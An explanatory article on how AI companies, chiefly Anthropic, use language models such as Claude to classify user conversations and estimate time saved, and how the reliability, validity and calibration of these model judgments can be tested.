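# Can AI systems reliably measure their own economic and behavioral impact?

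## What self-measurement is and how it works

In AI self-measurement, a language model measures how people use language models from the same company, and with what effect. Much of the published work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude reads large samples of its conversations with users and answers a fixed list of questions about each one: what the work was, how long a person would have needed to do it alone, whether it succeeded, and how the user and the model went about it. Anthropic pools the answers and publishes the totals. According to Anthropic's *Economic primitives* report (2026), outside economists have already based labor-market research on these data. Anthropic has also used the time estimates to project US productivity growth.

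A total like this in the news is built from hundreds of thousands of small judgments by a model, so it helps to follow one of them from the beginning.

### One conversation, start to finish

A hypothetical history teacher asks Claude for a six-week unit on the Industrial Revolution for fourteen-year-olds. Claude writes an outline. She finds week three too hard and has Claude redo it, then asks for a quiz, copies everything into a document and closes the window. The stored record of that exchange is called a transcript.

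Later, Anthropic's software draws the transcript into a random sample and passes it to a model judge, meaning a language model that labels, estimates or scores something. The judge is Claude again, in a separate run that starts from nothing except the transcript and a question. Anthropic published its prompts for the time questions in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), and the January 2026 report describes most of the others. For the teacher, the judge would work through something like this:

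- What was the task? The judge matches the conversation to an entry in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they consist of. Here that would be a teacher's lesson planning.
- How many hours would "a competent professional" have needed without AI? Anthropic instructs the judge to assume that this person already has the skills, the background information and the tools. The judge writes two to five sentences of reasoning and then a number. Say four hours.
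- How many minutes did the user spend? Nobody timed her, so the judge works from the text: how many messages she typed, how much she had to read, how long a person plausibly takes to think and check. Say twenty minutes. Four hours divided by twenty minutes gives a time-savings factor of 12.
- Did it succeed? The judge decides whether Claude completed the task. If the teacher discovers on Tuesday that half the quiz has wrong dates, that discovery is not in the transcript.
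- How did the two of them behave? Anthropic separates "automation", where the user hands over a task, from "augmentation", where the user and Claude work on it together. The redone third week would probably put the teacher under augmentation. The judge also rates, from 1 to 5, how much of the deciding she left to Claude. That is a different matter from automation: a request to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole job and leaves very little to decide.

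Software then groups the teacher's conversation with others on similar subjects and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or contains too few conversations. Claude writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, with instructions to leave out private details, and in a further pass removes groups whose summaries still contain some. For the time questions, Anthropic takes the median of all the estimates for the same O*NET task. The researcher sees only a line for lesson planning with a typical number of hours beside it.

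Her case is simpler than many. Businesses often build Claude into their own software through an API, which lets one program call another. Anthropic receives these requests separately, with nothing to link them, so the judge gets only one prompt and one reply, possibly from the middle of a much longer job.

### Why companies measure this way

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool for studying user conversations, describes several obstacles to having people read a sample of them. Users share private and business information, reading conversations all day is repetitive and can be distressing, and people send millions of messages daily, far more than any staff could read. The paper also says that companies publish little about usage partly because the data could show competitors who their customers are.

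A model judge almost completely solves the problem of scale. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running 100,000 conversations through the tool costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. The judge solves the privacy problem only partly. No human researcher has to read the teacher's conversation, but the protection depends on Claude leaving out private information, and the paper offers layers of safeguards and tests of them, with no formal guarantee. The definition of private information is broad, covering anything that could identify a village of a hundred people or a business of fifteen. A model judge has no effect on competitive pressure, because a company that can measure its impact cheaply still has the same reasons to keep the results to itself.

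The alternatives also have limits. Government statistics cover whole occupations and industries, so they miss individual uses such as writing a lesson plan on a Sunday evening. Randomized trials, in which researchers give AI to some workers and withhold it from others, measure effects directly, but each covers a narrow kind of work. Counting tasks is misleading because tasks vary in size. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who uses Claude for ten pull requests (proposed code changes) in one day. Nine are small documentation updates and one changes critical infrastructure. The count of ten is correct but gives almost no information about how much work Claude helped with, which is why the company wanted to estimate the size of each task.

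### Three meanings of "itself"

When an AI system measures "itself", the judge may be the same model that held the conversation, a model from the same family, or a model that the same company runs. An objection to one arrangement does not always apply to the others.

Anthropic's January 2026 report comes close to having a model judge itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the sampled conversations, most of which also ran on Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's (2026) summary of the report. One concern is that the judge shares the blind spots of the model it is judging. If Claude gave the teacher a wrong date for the first steam railway because it has that date wrong, Claude as judge will miss the error in the quiz. Researchers also worry about self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others.

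In other cases, the judge and the model it judges are different models from the same developer. In the mid-2026 edition of its economic reports, Anthropic noted that Opus, one of its most capable models, served 54% of sessions in the programming tool Claude Code but only 10% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products. Any single Claude model that judges such a mixture will be grading a lot of work by other Claude models. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so they probably share some blind spots, but finding out how many requires testing.

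The model used as the judge also changes over time. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 for its September 2025 report and Sonnet 4.5 for the next one. It had found earlier that different models can classify the same material differently, though it called the effects modest. If a share changes by a few points between two editions, part of the change may come from the new judge, and a reader comparing only the headline figures couldn't tell.

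Using a judge from a rival laboratory instead of Claude would reduce the worry about blind spots. But the company would still pick the conversations, write the questions and decide which answers to print, and it sells the product under study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered some of this control when it examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but kept the right to redact what METR published. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other AI developers. That may well be the true reason, and METR remained free to share its highest-level conclusions, but outsiders cannot check those conclusions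 against most of the evidence that supports them.

The remedies therefore differ. An independent auditor who uses Claude to analyze Claude's transcripts addresses the company's incentives but not the model's blind spots. Anthropic could address the blind spots by using a competitor's model as the judge, but its own incentives would remain.

### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, is the most useful thing to have. Anthropic checked its time estimates against tickets from JIRA, a program in which software teams list their tasks, using tickets on which developers had tracked the hours they actually spent. No such record exists for the teacher's task, though one can look for ground truth on similar tasks. She planned the unit with Claude, so there is no record of the Sunday she would have spent planning it alone. That Sunday is the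 counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI.

Measurements are reliable if they agree when repeated on the same thing. For example, a researcher can ask the judge how long the unit would take "a skilled professional", then ask again about an "employee with appropriate skills". Answers of 4 and 4.2 hours suggest that the judge is reliable, while answers of 4 and 11 hours suggest that it isn't. Anthropic ran this kind of check on 1,800 conversations for each wording, all from users who had agreed to share them. Such checks are easy to run because they need no ground truth, but they show little about accuracy, since a judge that answered "four hours" every time would also pass.

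A measurement is valid if it captures what its makers say it captures. A judge that marks a conversation as successful whenever the user signs off with "thanks" is reliable, because it will produce the same labels if run twice. It isn't a valid measure of success, because it measures politeness.

Estimates are well calibrated when their amounts are correct, not just their order. The invented figures below show two judges that are poorly calibrated in different ways.

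| Task | True hours | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worksheet | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A week of lessons | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A six-week unit | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 10.5 | 21 | 7 |

Judge A's estimate for every task is twice the true time. Judge B compresses the range by overestimating the time for the worksheet and underestimating the time for the unit. The unit actually takes sixteen times as long as the worksheet, but Judge B's estimates make it only four times as long.

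Published evaluations often report correlations, and it is worth seeing what these do with Judges A and B. Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho (ρ), compares only the order of two lists. It runs from -1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. With n items and no ties, and with d standing for the gap between an item's ranks in the two lists,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If a judge ranks five tasks correctly except for swapping two neighbors, Σd² = 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Judges A and B rank every task correctly, so ρ = 1 for both.

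Log correlation (r_log) is the ordinary correlation between the logarithms of two quantities. It suits working times because they range from minutes to days, and on raw hours a single forty-hour job could outweigh dozens of short ones. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as the step from 10 hours to 20. Log correlation takes distances into account, but it still gives both judges a perfect 1. Doubling every estimate shifts the logarithms up by a constant, and Judge B's compression halves the distances between them. The points stay on a straight line in both cases, and correlation measures only how closely they fit one.

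Judge A's total is still twice the true figure, and Judge B's is a third too low. The right order may be enough to learn whether people bring Claude longer tasks for lesson planning than for invoices, but a national productivity figure needs the right sizes. When Anthropic chose its newer measures, it mainly tested for what it calls "directional accuracy", which roughly means that a higher reading goes with more of what is being measured. That standard is reasonable for comparisons but weak for totals. Anthropic also warned readers against treating any of the measures as exact.

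### Two years of self-measurement

Anthropic built the tool before using it to study economics. The company's *Clio* (2024) announced the system on December 12. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations", and since August 2026 the company has called the system Anthropic Insights. Clio sorted consumer conversations by topic and included no questions about hours or wages. Part of its purpose was safety. Anthropic's enforcement staff used it, for instance, to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation had broken the rules.

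The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring report, followed on February 10, 2025. It matched conversations to O*NET tasks and introduced the split between automation and augmentation. Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark argued in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that society needs information about what AI is doing to the world, and described the index as a way to contribute data.

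Other companies were doing comparable work by then. In July 2025, Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft published *Working with AI*, which used a language model to match conversations with Bing Copilot to work activities in O*NET. That September, Chatterji and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and academic economists, published *How People Use ChatGPT*, which used automated classifiers to sort messages by topic and purpose without any researcher reading them. Anthropic's index began including business traffic through the API the same month.

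Anthropic introduced time estimates on November 25, 2025, using a sample of 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service. On January 15, 2026, it added five simple measures, which it calls economic "primitives" and obtains by asking Claude about each transcript. They cover the complexity of the task, the skills of the user and the AI, the purpose (work, coursework or personal), the AI's autonomy, and success. The sample for these measures was a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API transcripts, all from one week in November.

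By mid-2026, more and more Claude sessions were long tasks that the model carried out largely alone, and Anthropic conceded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. It replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. It also linked usage data to a survey, which let it compare what Claude inferred from about 9,700 people's sessions with what those people reported themselves.

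In September 2026 Anthropic applied the approach to its own laboratory. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a laboratory allocates its computing power. To measure the share of research that AI leads, Anthropic relied on ratings by Claude, so Claude was now judging work that goes into building its successors.

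## Sorting conversations into categories

Most published figures on AI use depend on sorting conversations into categories. Before Anthropic can report how long lesson planning takes, or what share of conversations involve it, Claude has to identify which conversations are about lesson planning. Errors in this sorting affect every later figure, including the hours saved.

### From a chat to a category

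A researcher using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio) first writes a question to ask about every conversation in the sample. Software can compute some answers without a model, such as how many messages the user sent. Claude answers the other questions by picking from a list, giving a number or writing free text. Choices and numbers only need counting, but free text takes more work because hundreds of thousands of differently worded sentences have to be grouped into a manageable set of categories.

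Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with chats from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. In one, a user wants a caption for a short video about why local small businesses should use video marketing.

1. Claude summarizes the request in a sentence: the user wants a caption for a video about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. "Video marketing" has become "digital marketing" along the way. That does no harm here, but the grouping works from the summary and not the chat, so it can't correct such a slip.
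2. An embedding model turns the sentence into a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so each conversation becomes a point in space, and software can measure how far apart two conversations are.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the points into k groups, or clusters.
4. The tool drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
5. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a name and a description. The caption request ends up in "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
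6. Claude arranges the clusters under broader headings. This one goes under social media content, and then under digital marketing.

The third step determines how large each category turns out to be. The researcher chooses k, which can run to many thousands. If xᵢ is the position of conversation i and c₁ to c_k are the centers of the clusters, k-means looks for centers that make

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

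as small as possible, which means that conversations should lie close to the center of their own cluster. It assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. The algorithm will divide the data into k groups whether or not k natural groups exist. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they usually don't: types of conversation shade into one another, and the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

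Matching conversations to O*NET works differently because the categories exist in advance. There are about 20,000 O*NET tasks, too many to fit into one prompt for the Claude models of early 2025. In the first Anthropic Economic Index paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) therefore arranged the tasks in a tree. They embedded the task descriptions, divided them into groups of about 40, and had Claude propose broader headings, remove duplicates and assign each task to a heading. Claude can then match a conversation to a task by choosing a branch at each level, without seeing the full list.

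*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used a slower method and a coarser level of O*NET, with 332 work activities such as "Edit written materials or documents". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked each conversation against every activity, 20 at a time because larger batches lowered accuracy. It did this once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. An average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's.

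These choices affect the published percentages. If a history teacher plans a unit and writes a quiz in one chat, Anthropic assigns the chat to a single free-text cluster, while Microsoft would divide it equally among all the activities it matched. Differences between the two companies' percentages therefore partly reflect their counting rules.

O*NET adds difficulties that no model can remove. Handa and colleagues point out that many tasks are nearly the same across several occupations, so chance can determine which occupation a conversation counts toward. The database also changes slowly and describes American jobs. Matching a conversation to a task gives little evidence of who is doing the task, so a request for basic omelette instructions may count toward cooks even if the person asking isn't one.

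### How well the topic labels hold up

Tamkin and colleagues tested each stage by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They then checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters. Nearly all the cluster names fit, and on average about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Most of these were borderline. For example, a request to analyze a stock might be in a cluster about business case studies.

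The 3% figure is encouraging, but the reviewers checked only for conversations that did not belong in a cluster, not for conversations missing from it. Even if 97% of the conversations in a lesson-planning cluster belonged there, the cluster could contain only half of all lesson planning, with the rest under "create quizzes" or "help with history topics". Tamkin and colleagues note that several clusters may describe the same behavior.

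A further test did cover missing conversations. The researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics, and checked whether Clio could recover the topics. It sorted 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged only from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. On a second set of chats about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because Claude tended to avoid writing convincing examples. The test was easier than real use because Claude wrote each chat to fit a topic, whereas real users often change topics, and because the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct headings. When Clio had to create its own headings, it put many questions about geopolitics under one that also covered technology troubleshooting.

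Nearly all of this evidence concerns topics. The one exception in the manual review was a rating of how harmful a conversation looked. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original paper did not validate questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, and it warns against citing that paper's accuracy figures in support of clusters based on such questions. For example, the "97% accurate" figure does not support a claim about frustrated users.

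### What human annotators agree on

OpenAI and Microsoft checked their classifiers by having people label the same conversations. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

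Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. Suppose two people each check a conversation against 100 possible activities and mark five as matching, with only two in common. They agree on 94 of the 100, but 92 of those are activities neither person marked. Of the eight activities that at least one person marked, they agree on two. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37.

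Microsoft's results look similar. Three authors independently labeled 195 conversations. The team used 95 to improve its prompts and kept 100 for the final test. Raw agreement between all raters, including the model, was well over 90% because very few activities match any given conversation, but the kappas are lower. The last row of the table comes from a separate check by Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), who tried Microsoft's task-completion classifier on WildChat.

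| Microsoft label | κ between people | κ between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Activity the user is attempting | 0.41 to 0.58 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Activity the AI performs | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| Whether the AI completed the task | 0.25 | 0.12 and 0.29 |

Tomlinson and colleagues also had the model rate, on a six-point scale, how much of an activity the AI could handle. Two human raters differed by about one point on average. The model differed from human raters by slightly more, 1.06 points for user goals and 1.23 for AI actions. Random ratings would differ by 1.94 points. The model's ratings therefore carry some information, but not much about any single conversation.

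OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also compared its classifiers with human judgments of WildChat messages. A critical blog post of the same title, by Thoughtful Technologist, reports that the comparison used 149 conversations and that agreement between the human annotators was κ = 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on interaction quality. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, agreement between a pair of OpenAI's annotators was 0.27 on O*NET work activities. Because the annotators barely agreed on interaction quality, their judgments provide little basis for testing whether a classifier labels it correctly.

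Tomlinson and colleagues attribute low agreement to the categories. One can often argue equally well that an activity does or does not apply, and in those cases a disagreement with the model isn't evidence of a mistake. This is a fair defense of the model, but the totals are still uncertain. If two careful people would put different shares of traffic under "communicating", a published share reflects one reading among several. A model will also tend to resolve close calls the same way every time, so its choices may not cancel out over a million conversations.

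Agreement between runs of a model shows that its labels are reliable, but not that they are valid. In *Where can AI be used?* (2026), which sorted items into a detailed scheme of work activities, versions of an AI pipeline agreed with each other much more than they agreed with people, or than people agreed among themselves. After the study's annotators had chosen their own labels, they saw the model's labels and reasons, and in 81% of cases they rated the model's label as good as theirs or better. Several labels may have been acceptable, or the model's fluent explanations may have persuaded the annotators.

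Blind checks, in which people choose a label before seeing the model's, avoid that second possibility. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) had 14 people assign software tools for AI agents to O*NET categories this way and compared their labels with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The people and the model agreed on 74% of individual tools (κ = 0.57) and on 78% of the servers that bundle the tools (κ = 0.32). Both measures are worth reporting, because agreement on servers was higher by percentage but lower by kappa. These figures cover only the broadest O*NET headings, and agreement was worse at finer levels.

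Agreement between classifiers and people can be better when the categories are clearer. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) reports a κ of 0.74 between its classifier of what people used AI for and the consensus of two blind human reviewers. Agreement can also be much worse, as in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which tested a classifier that marked each user message as collaborative or directive, a distinction close to Anthropic's augmentation and automation. Agreement among three annotators was 0.51, and the classifier's agreement with them ranged from 0.20 to 0.40 depending on the task.

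None of these figures automatically applies to a new setting. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Microsoft's method to its workplace assistant and referred readers to the earlier paper for validation. But they used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o, and studied office workers instead of users of a free consumer chatbot. The old kappas may still be roughly right, but confirming that would require a new check.

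### Questions that mislead

Anthropic had a similar problem with its tool in 2026, when it let three outside groups run studies on Claude data. Small changes in a question's wording can move conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Its staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not because each new round of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats and check Claude's answers.

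Some questions that did well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, and Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in it. A question that works on short, playful chats can fail on a long session about a contract. WildChat is good for finding questions that fail outright, but success there is weak evidence that a question will work on other traffic. OpenAI's use of WildChat is somewhat safer because the chats are at least with ChatGPT.

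Researchers at the University of Oxford were studying how people feel while using Claude. Before giving them the data, Anthropic removed all the output for one of their questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the cluster descriptions misleading. Its staff found the problem in the final results, when they manually reviewed every cluster from the three studies. Such a review catches only descriptions that look odd, so it would probably have missed categories that were wrong but plausible.

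A common cause of misclassification is a question that requires an answer the conversation doesn't contain. Anthropic's example is asking for each user's attitude toward running. Someone who wants book recommendations has revealed nothing about running, but Claude has to answer, and might infer that the user prefers sedentary activities. Anthropic warns most strongly about questions that ask for problems in a conversation, because Claude will find one if told to. The names given to clusters of conversations can then make these problems sound even worse.

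The same problem can distort an ordinary economic question. Suppose a researcher has Claude answer, for each of 1,000 conversations, "Which part of the user's job does this conversation help with?" In 400 of them the user is clearly at work, and 40 of those users are teachers. The other 600 include pupils asking about the First World War and parents planning birthday parties. Claude has to choose a job for each of these too, so it files the parties under event management and 210 of the pupils' questions under teaching. The researcher then reports that 250 conversations, or 25%, help teachers, when only 40 came from teachers at work.

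A better version would be: "Does anything in the conversation show that the user is doing paid work? If so, which part of the job does it help with? If not, answer 'not applicable'." If Claude follows this correctly, it sets 600 conversations aside and leaves 40 under teaching. Those 40 are 10% of work conversations and 4% of all conversations, so the researcher has to state which percentage she means. With the new wording, Claude can instead miss conversations that are paid work. A teacher who types only "ten questions on steam engines" gives no sign of being at work, so the researcher should read some of the "not applicable" chats in a public dataset as well as the others.

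Readers can often spot a forced question from the published table. If every conversation is assigned an attitude, a job or a problem, and there is no row for "none" or "unclear", the question probably didn't allow those answers. Microsoft's method allows a conversation to match no work activity. Anthropic also suggests using a separate classifier first to select the conversations where the question makes sense.

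### Sizes that change and chats that wander

Even a well-worded question can give unstable numbers when the answers are free text. Anthropic states that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same activity in different words, and k-means may then split that activity across clusters. The tool also merges clusters that are too small to release, which can put unrelated activities under one name.

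Suppose one run puts 900 conversations under "create lesson plans and quizzes", and the next run on the same conversations puts 520 under "design lesson plans" and 380 under "write quizzes and worksheets". Someone tracking lesson planning would see a 42% fall, although no user did anything differently. Repeating the run shows how large this effect is. Anthropic recommends using multiple-choice categories to measure how common something is, and free-text clusters to show what each category contains.

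Chats that cover several subjects cause a different error that a second run won't reveal. As of May 2026, Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span multiple topics, but each gets only one description. If the teacher finishes her quiz and then wants help with a tax form, only one of the two tasks is counted. The omissions aren't random, since in the original tests, when Claude's summary of a long chat left something out, it typically kept the more harmful request if there was one. A researcher can measure the loss on public chats by having people list every topic and comparing the lists with the summaries.

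OpenAI avoids part of this by labeling messages instead of whole conversations. Its classifier receives up to ten earlier messages as context but labels only the latest. This works well when the subject changes but causes problems with small talk. Thoughtful Technologist ran OpenAI's published prompt on an invented work conversation that ended with a casual message, and the classifier labeled that message as not work. Since Chatterji and colleagues report that more than 70% of usage is unrelated to work, it would help to know how many of those messages are a "thanks" at the end of a work session.

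Conclusions about what companies use AI for can also depend on whether a study counts messages or people. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of business customers, sorted each message into one of 60 task categories. It reported each task's share of messages and the share of weekly users who did the task at least once. Legal questions and market research were common among workers but made up relatively few messages.

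### Checking labels against automatic records

A model's labels can sometimes be checked against a record that does not depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work, including building something new, fixing something broken and planning a change. Claude Code also automatically records usage data, called telemetry, such as whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. Of the sessions the model labeled as creating or modifying code, more than 90% showed code changes in the telemetry.

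This is a better check than asking another model, which could misread a session in the same way. A confident message that the code is finished doesn't change the line count. The same study also handled missing evidence sensibly. When Claude inferred users' occupations, it had instructions not to treat coding as proof of a programming job and to leave a session unclassified if nothing pointed to an occupation. It left about 30% of sessions unclassified.

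However, the 90% figure shows only that sessions labeled as code-changing usually did change code, not how many code-changing sessions received another label, such as planning. Correcting the totals statistically would require both error rates.

Telemetry of this kind also can't separate building from fixing, since both change lines of code. Line counts therefore can't confirm one of the study's main findings, that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, though the fall may well be real. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, and adds that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

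A record of changed lines also doesn't show whether anyone kept the code or whether it was worth writing, and most chats leave no such record. When the history teacher copies her quiz into a document, no log records whether the text was a quiz, a worksheet or a letter to parents, so the only evidence for the label is the text that Claude has already read.

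## Estimating how long the work would take a person unaided

Once a conversation has a label, the judge estimates how many hours the work would have taken without AI. It estimated four hours for the history teacher's six-week unit. This is a prediction about work the teacher did not do unaided, and people have long been poor at predicting how long work will take.

### How well people do it

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to expect a task to go smoothly even when similar tasks have run late before. The best-known demonstration came in 1994, when Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students how soon they would finish their honors theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took nearly 56. Even their forecasts assuming everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49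 days.

The same research found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. People planning their own work picture the steps and leave out interruptions, while observers have no such plan to make them optimistic. Since a model judge is always estimating someone else's time, the planning fallacy is no reason to expect its estimates to be too short. In most of the tests below, they were too long.

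Researchers have studied software estimates extensively because companies base prices and deadlines on them. Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen reviewed surveys of software projects in 2003 and found that projects typically took 30 to 40% more effort than planned. Estimates also vary when the same person repeats them. In 2007, Stein Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced professionals estimate 60 development tasks, including six tasks that each person estimated twice. A person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average, which means at least one of them must have been well off. The correlation between the two estimates was about 0.7.

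Knowing the work improves an estimate only to a point, because a lot of the time goes to problems that nobody can see at the start. A developer who knows the code well enough to tell which lines to change still can't foresee that the change will break a test in an unrelated file and take her the afternoon to fix.

Even people who have just done the work can misjudge how AI affected the time it took. In 2025 METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Several checks of model judges use human estimates as the standard, so those checks share this weakness.

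### Anthropic's test against tracked hours

For the first part of its November 2025 validation, Anthropic reworded the prompt for 1,800 conversations and found log correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the resulting time estimates. These estimates were more consistent than those of Grimstad and Jørgensen's experts, although rewording a prompt isn't quite the same test as asking a person again weeks later. The check would also miss a consistent difference between wordings, such as one always producing estimates 30% higher than another.

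The second part used the JIRA tickets from open-source software projects. Each ticket included the developers' own estimate and the hours they later recorded. Anthropic compared both sets of estimates with the recorded hours on 1,000 tickets. The last column below is the squared log correlation, which gives the share of the variation in log hours that the estimates account for.

| Estimator | ρ | r_log | r_log² |
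|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | 23% |

Anthropic concluded that Claude's estimates were only slightly worse than the developers' own. That is fair for rank order, but the gap in log correlation is much larger, with the developers' estimates accounting for more than twice as much of the variation. Log correlation gives a lot of weight to extremes, so the developers were probably better at recognizing very short and very long tasks.

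Claude saw only a ticket's title and description, while the developers knew the codebase and the background to the request, and had seen how long similar tickets took. The developers' estimates may also have influenced the recorded hours. A developer who has told her colleagues "four hours" may stop polishing after four hours, or round her time log to four. Either habit would raise the correlation between developers' estimates and recorded hours. The gap between 0.67 and 0.46 therefore reflects differences in circumstances as well as in skill.

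The ten examples Anthropic added to the prompt were completed tasks with their recorded hours. They lowered the rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.39 and raised the log correlation from 0.46 to 0.48. With 1,000 tickets, chance can move a correlation by 0.02 or 0.03, so the improvement may not be real. Examples are most likely to help by showing Claude how long a typical ticket takes, which would correct estimates that are all too high or too low, but neither correlation measures that kind of improvement.

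A bigger question is how far the test results apply to conversations. Claude had to return a number with no explanation for the tickets, but for transcripts it writes a few sentences of reasoning first and sees the finished work as well as the request. Seeing the finished work ought to help, but it can also mislead. A transcript that ends in a ten-line fix may not show that a person would have spent a day finding which ten lines to change. Claude can also produce six pages where a teacher would have written one, and an estimate based on the time needed to write six pages will be too high.

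The tickets also cover only software. Anthropic used the same method to estimate that the average task people bring to Claude would take 1.4 hours unaided. The average was 2.0 hours for management tasks, 1.8 for legal tasks and 1.7 for education tasks. There were no tracked hours in these three fields to compare with the estimates, and Anthropic acknowledges that it lacks real-world data to validate them.

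### Right order, wrong hours

On the tickets, Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, much more than the developers did. This is compression, the same error the invented Judge B made in the lesson-planning example. Claude's estimates also tended to be too high overall. Anthropic concluded that the real differences between tasks may be larger than its published figures show, and that the real times may be slightly shorter.

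Judge B's total was a third too low. Over a wider range of task lengths, compression can do more damage. Suppose a judge estimates three tasks like this:

| Task | True minutes | Estimated minutes | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an email | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Write a quiz | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Plan a full course | 600 | 180 | 0.3 |
| Total | 665 | 260 | 0.39 |

The judge's estimates add up to 39% of the true total, because 600 of the 665 true minutes belong to the task it underestimated most. It still ranks the tasks correctly, so ρ = 1, and the log correlation is above 0.999. The typical task also looks well estimated, since the median is exactly right and the geometric mean (the average taken on the log scale) is 60 minutes against a true 56.

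The direction of the error depends on how many long tasks there are and how long they run. With a hundred emails and one course, the same judge would estimate 2,180 minutes, nearly double the true 1,100. Knowing that a judge compresses its estimates therefore isn't enough to tell whether its total is too high or too low.

A simple equation separates the two faults:

log(estimate) = α + β · log(true time) + error.

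If β is 1, the judge keeps the proportions between tasks, and α shows whether its estimates are consistently too high or too low. If β is below 1, the judge compresses the differences between tasks. In the table β is about 0.46, so a task that actually takes 100 times as long as another gets an estimate only about 8 times as long. A validation study that published α and β along with the correlation would give readers most of what they need to assess a total.

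A sensible guesser who knows little about a task will compress her estimates somewhat. If she sees only the words "fix login bug", which could mean ten minutes of work or three days, she will guess something in between every time. Her guess will be too high for the quick bugs and too low for the slow ones. If she always guesses the average log time of the tasks that look alike to her, β equals the square of the log correlation. Claude's log correlation of 0.46 would give a β of 0.21. Claude's actual β on the tickets may differ, but the calculation shows that a poorly informed judge can compress severely without any error in reasoning.

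If lack of information causes the compression, full transcripts should reduce it. Evidence from METR and from a study of AI benchmarks is relevant but inconclusive.

### METR's check on coding sessions

In February 2026, METR examined whether records of coding sessions could replace expensive trials. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated in January. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarizing the agent's actions but kept the code changes intact. OpenAI's GPT-5, which comes from a different company than Claude Code, then estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would have needed to produce the same successful output.

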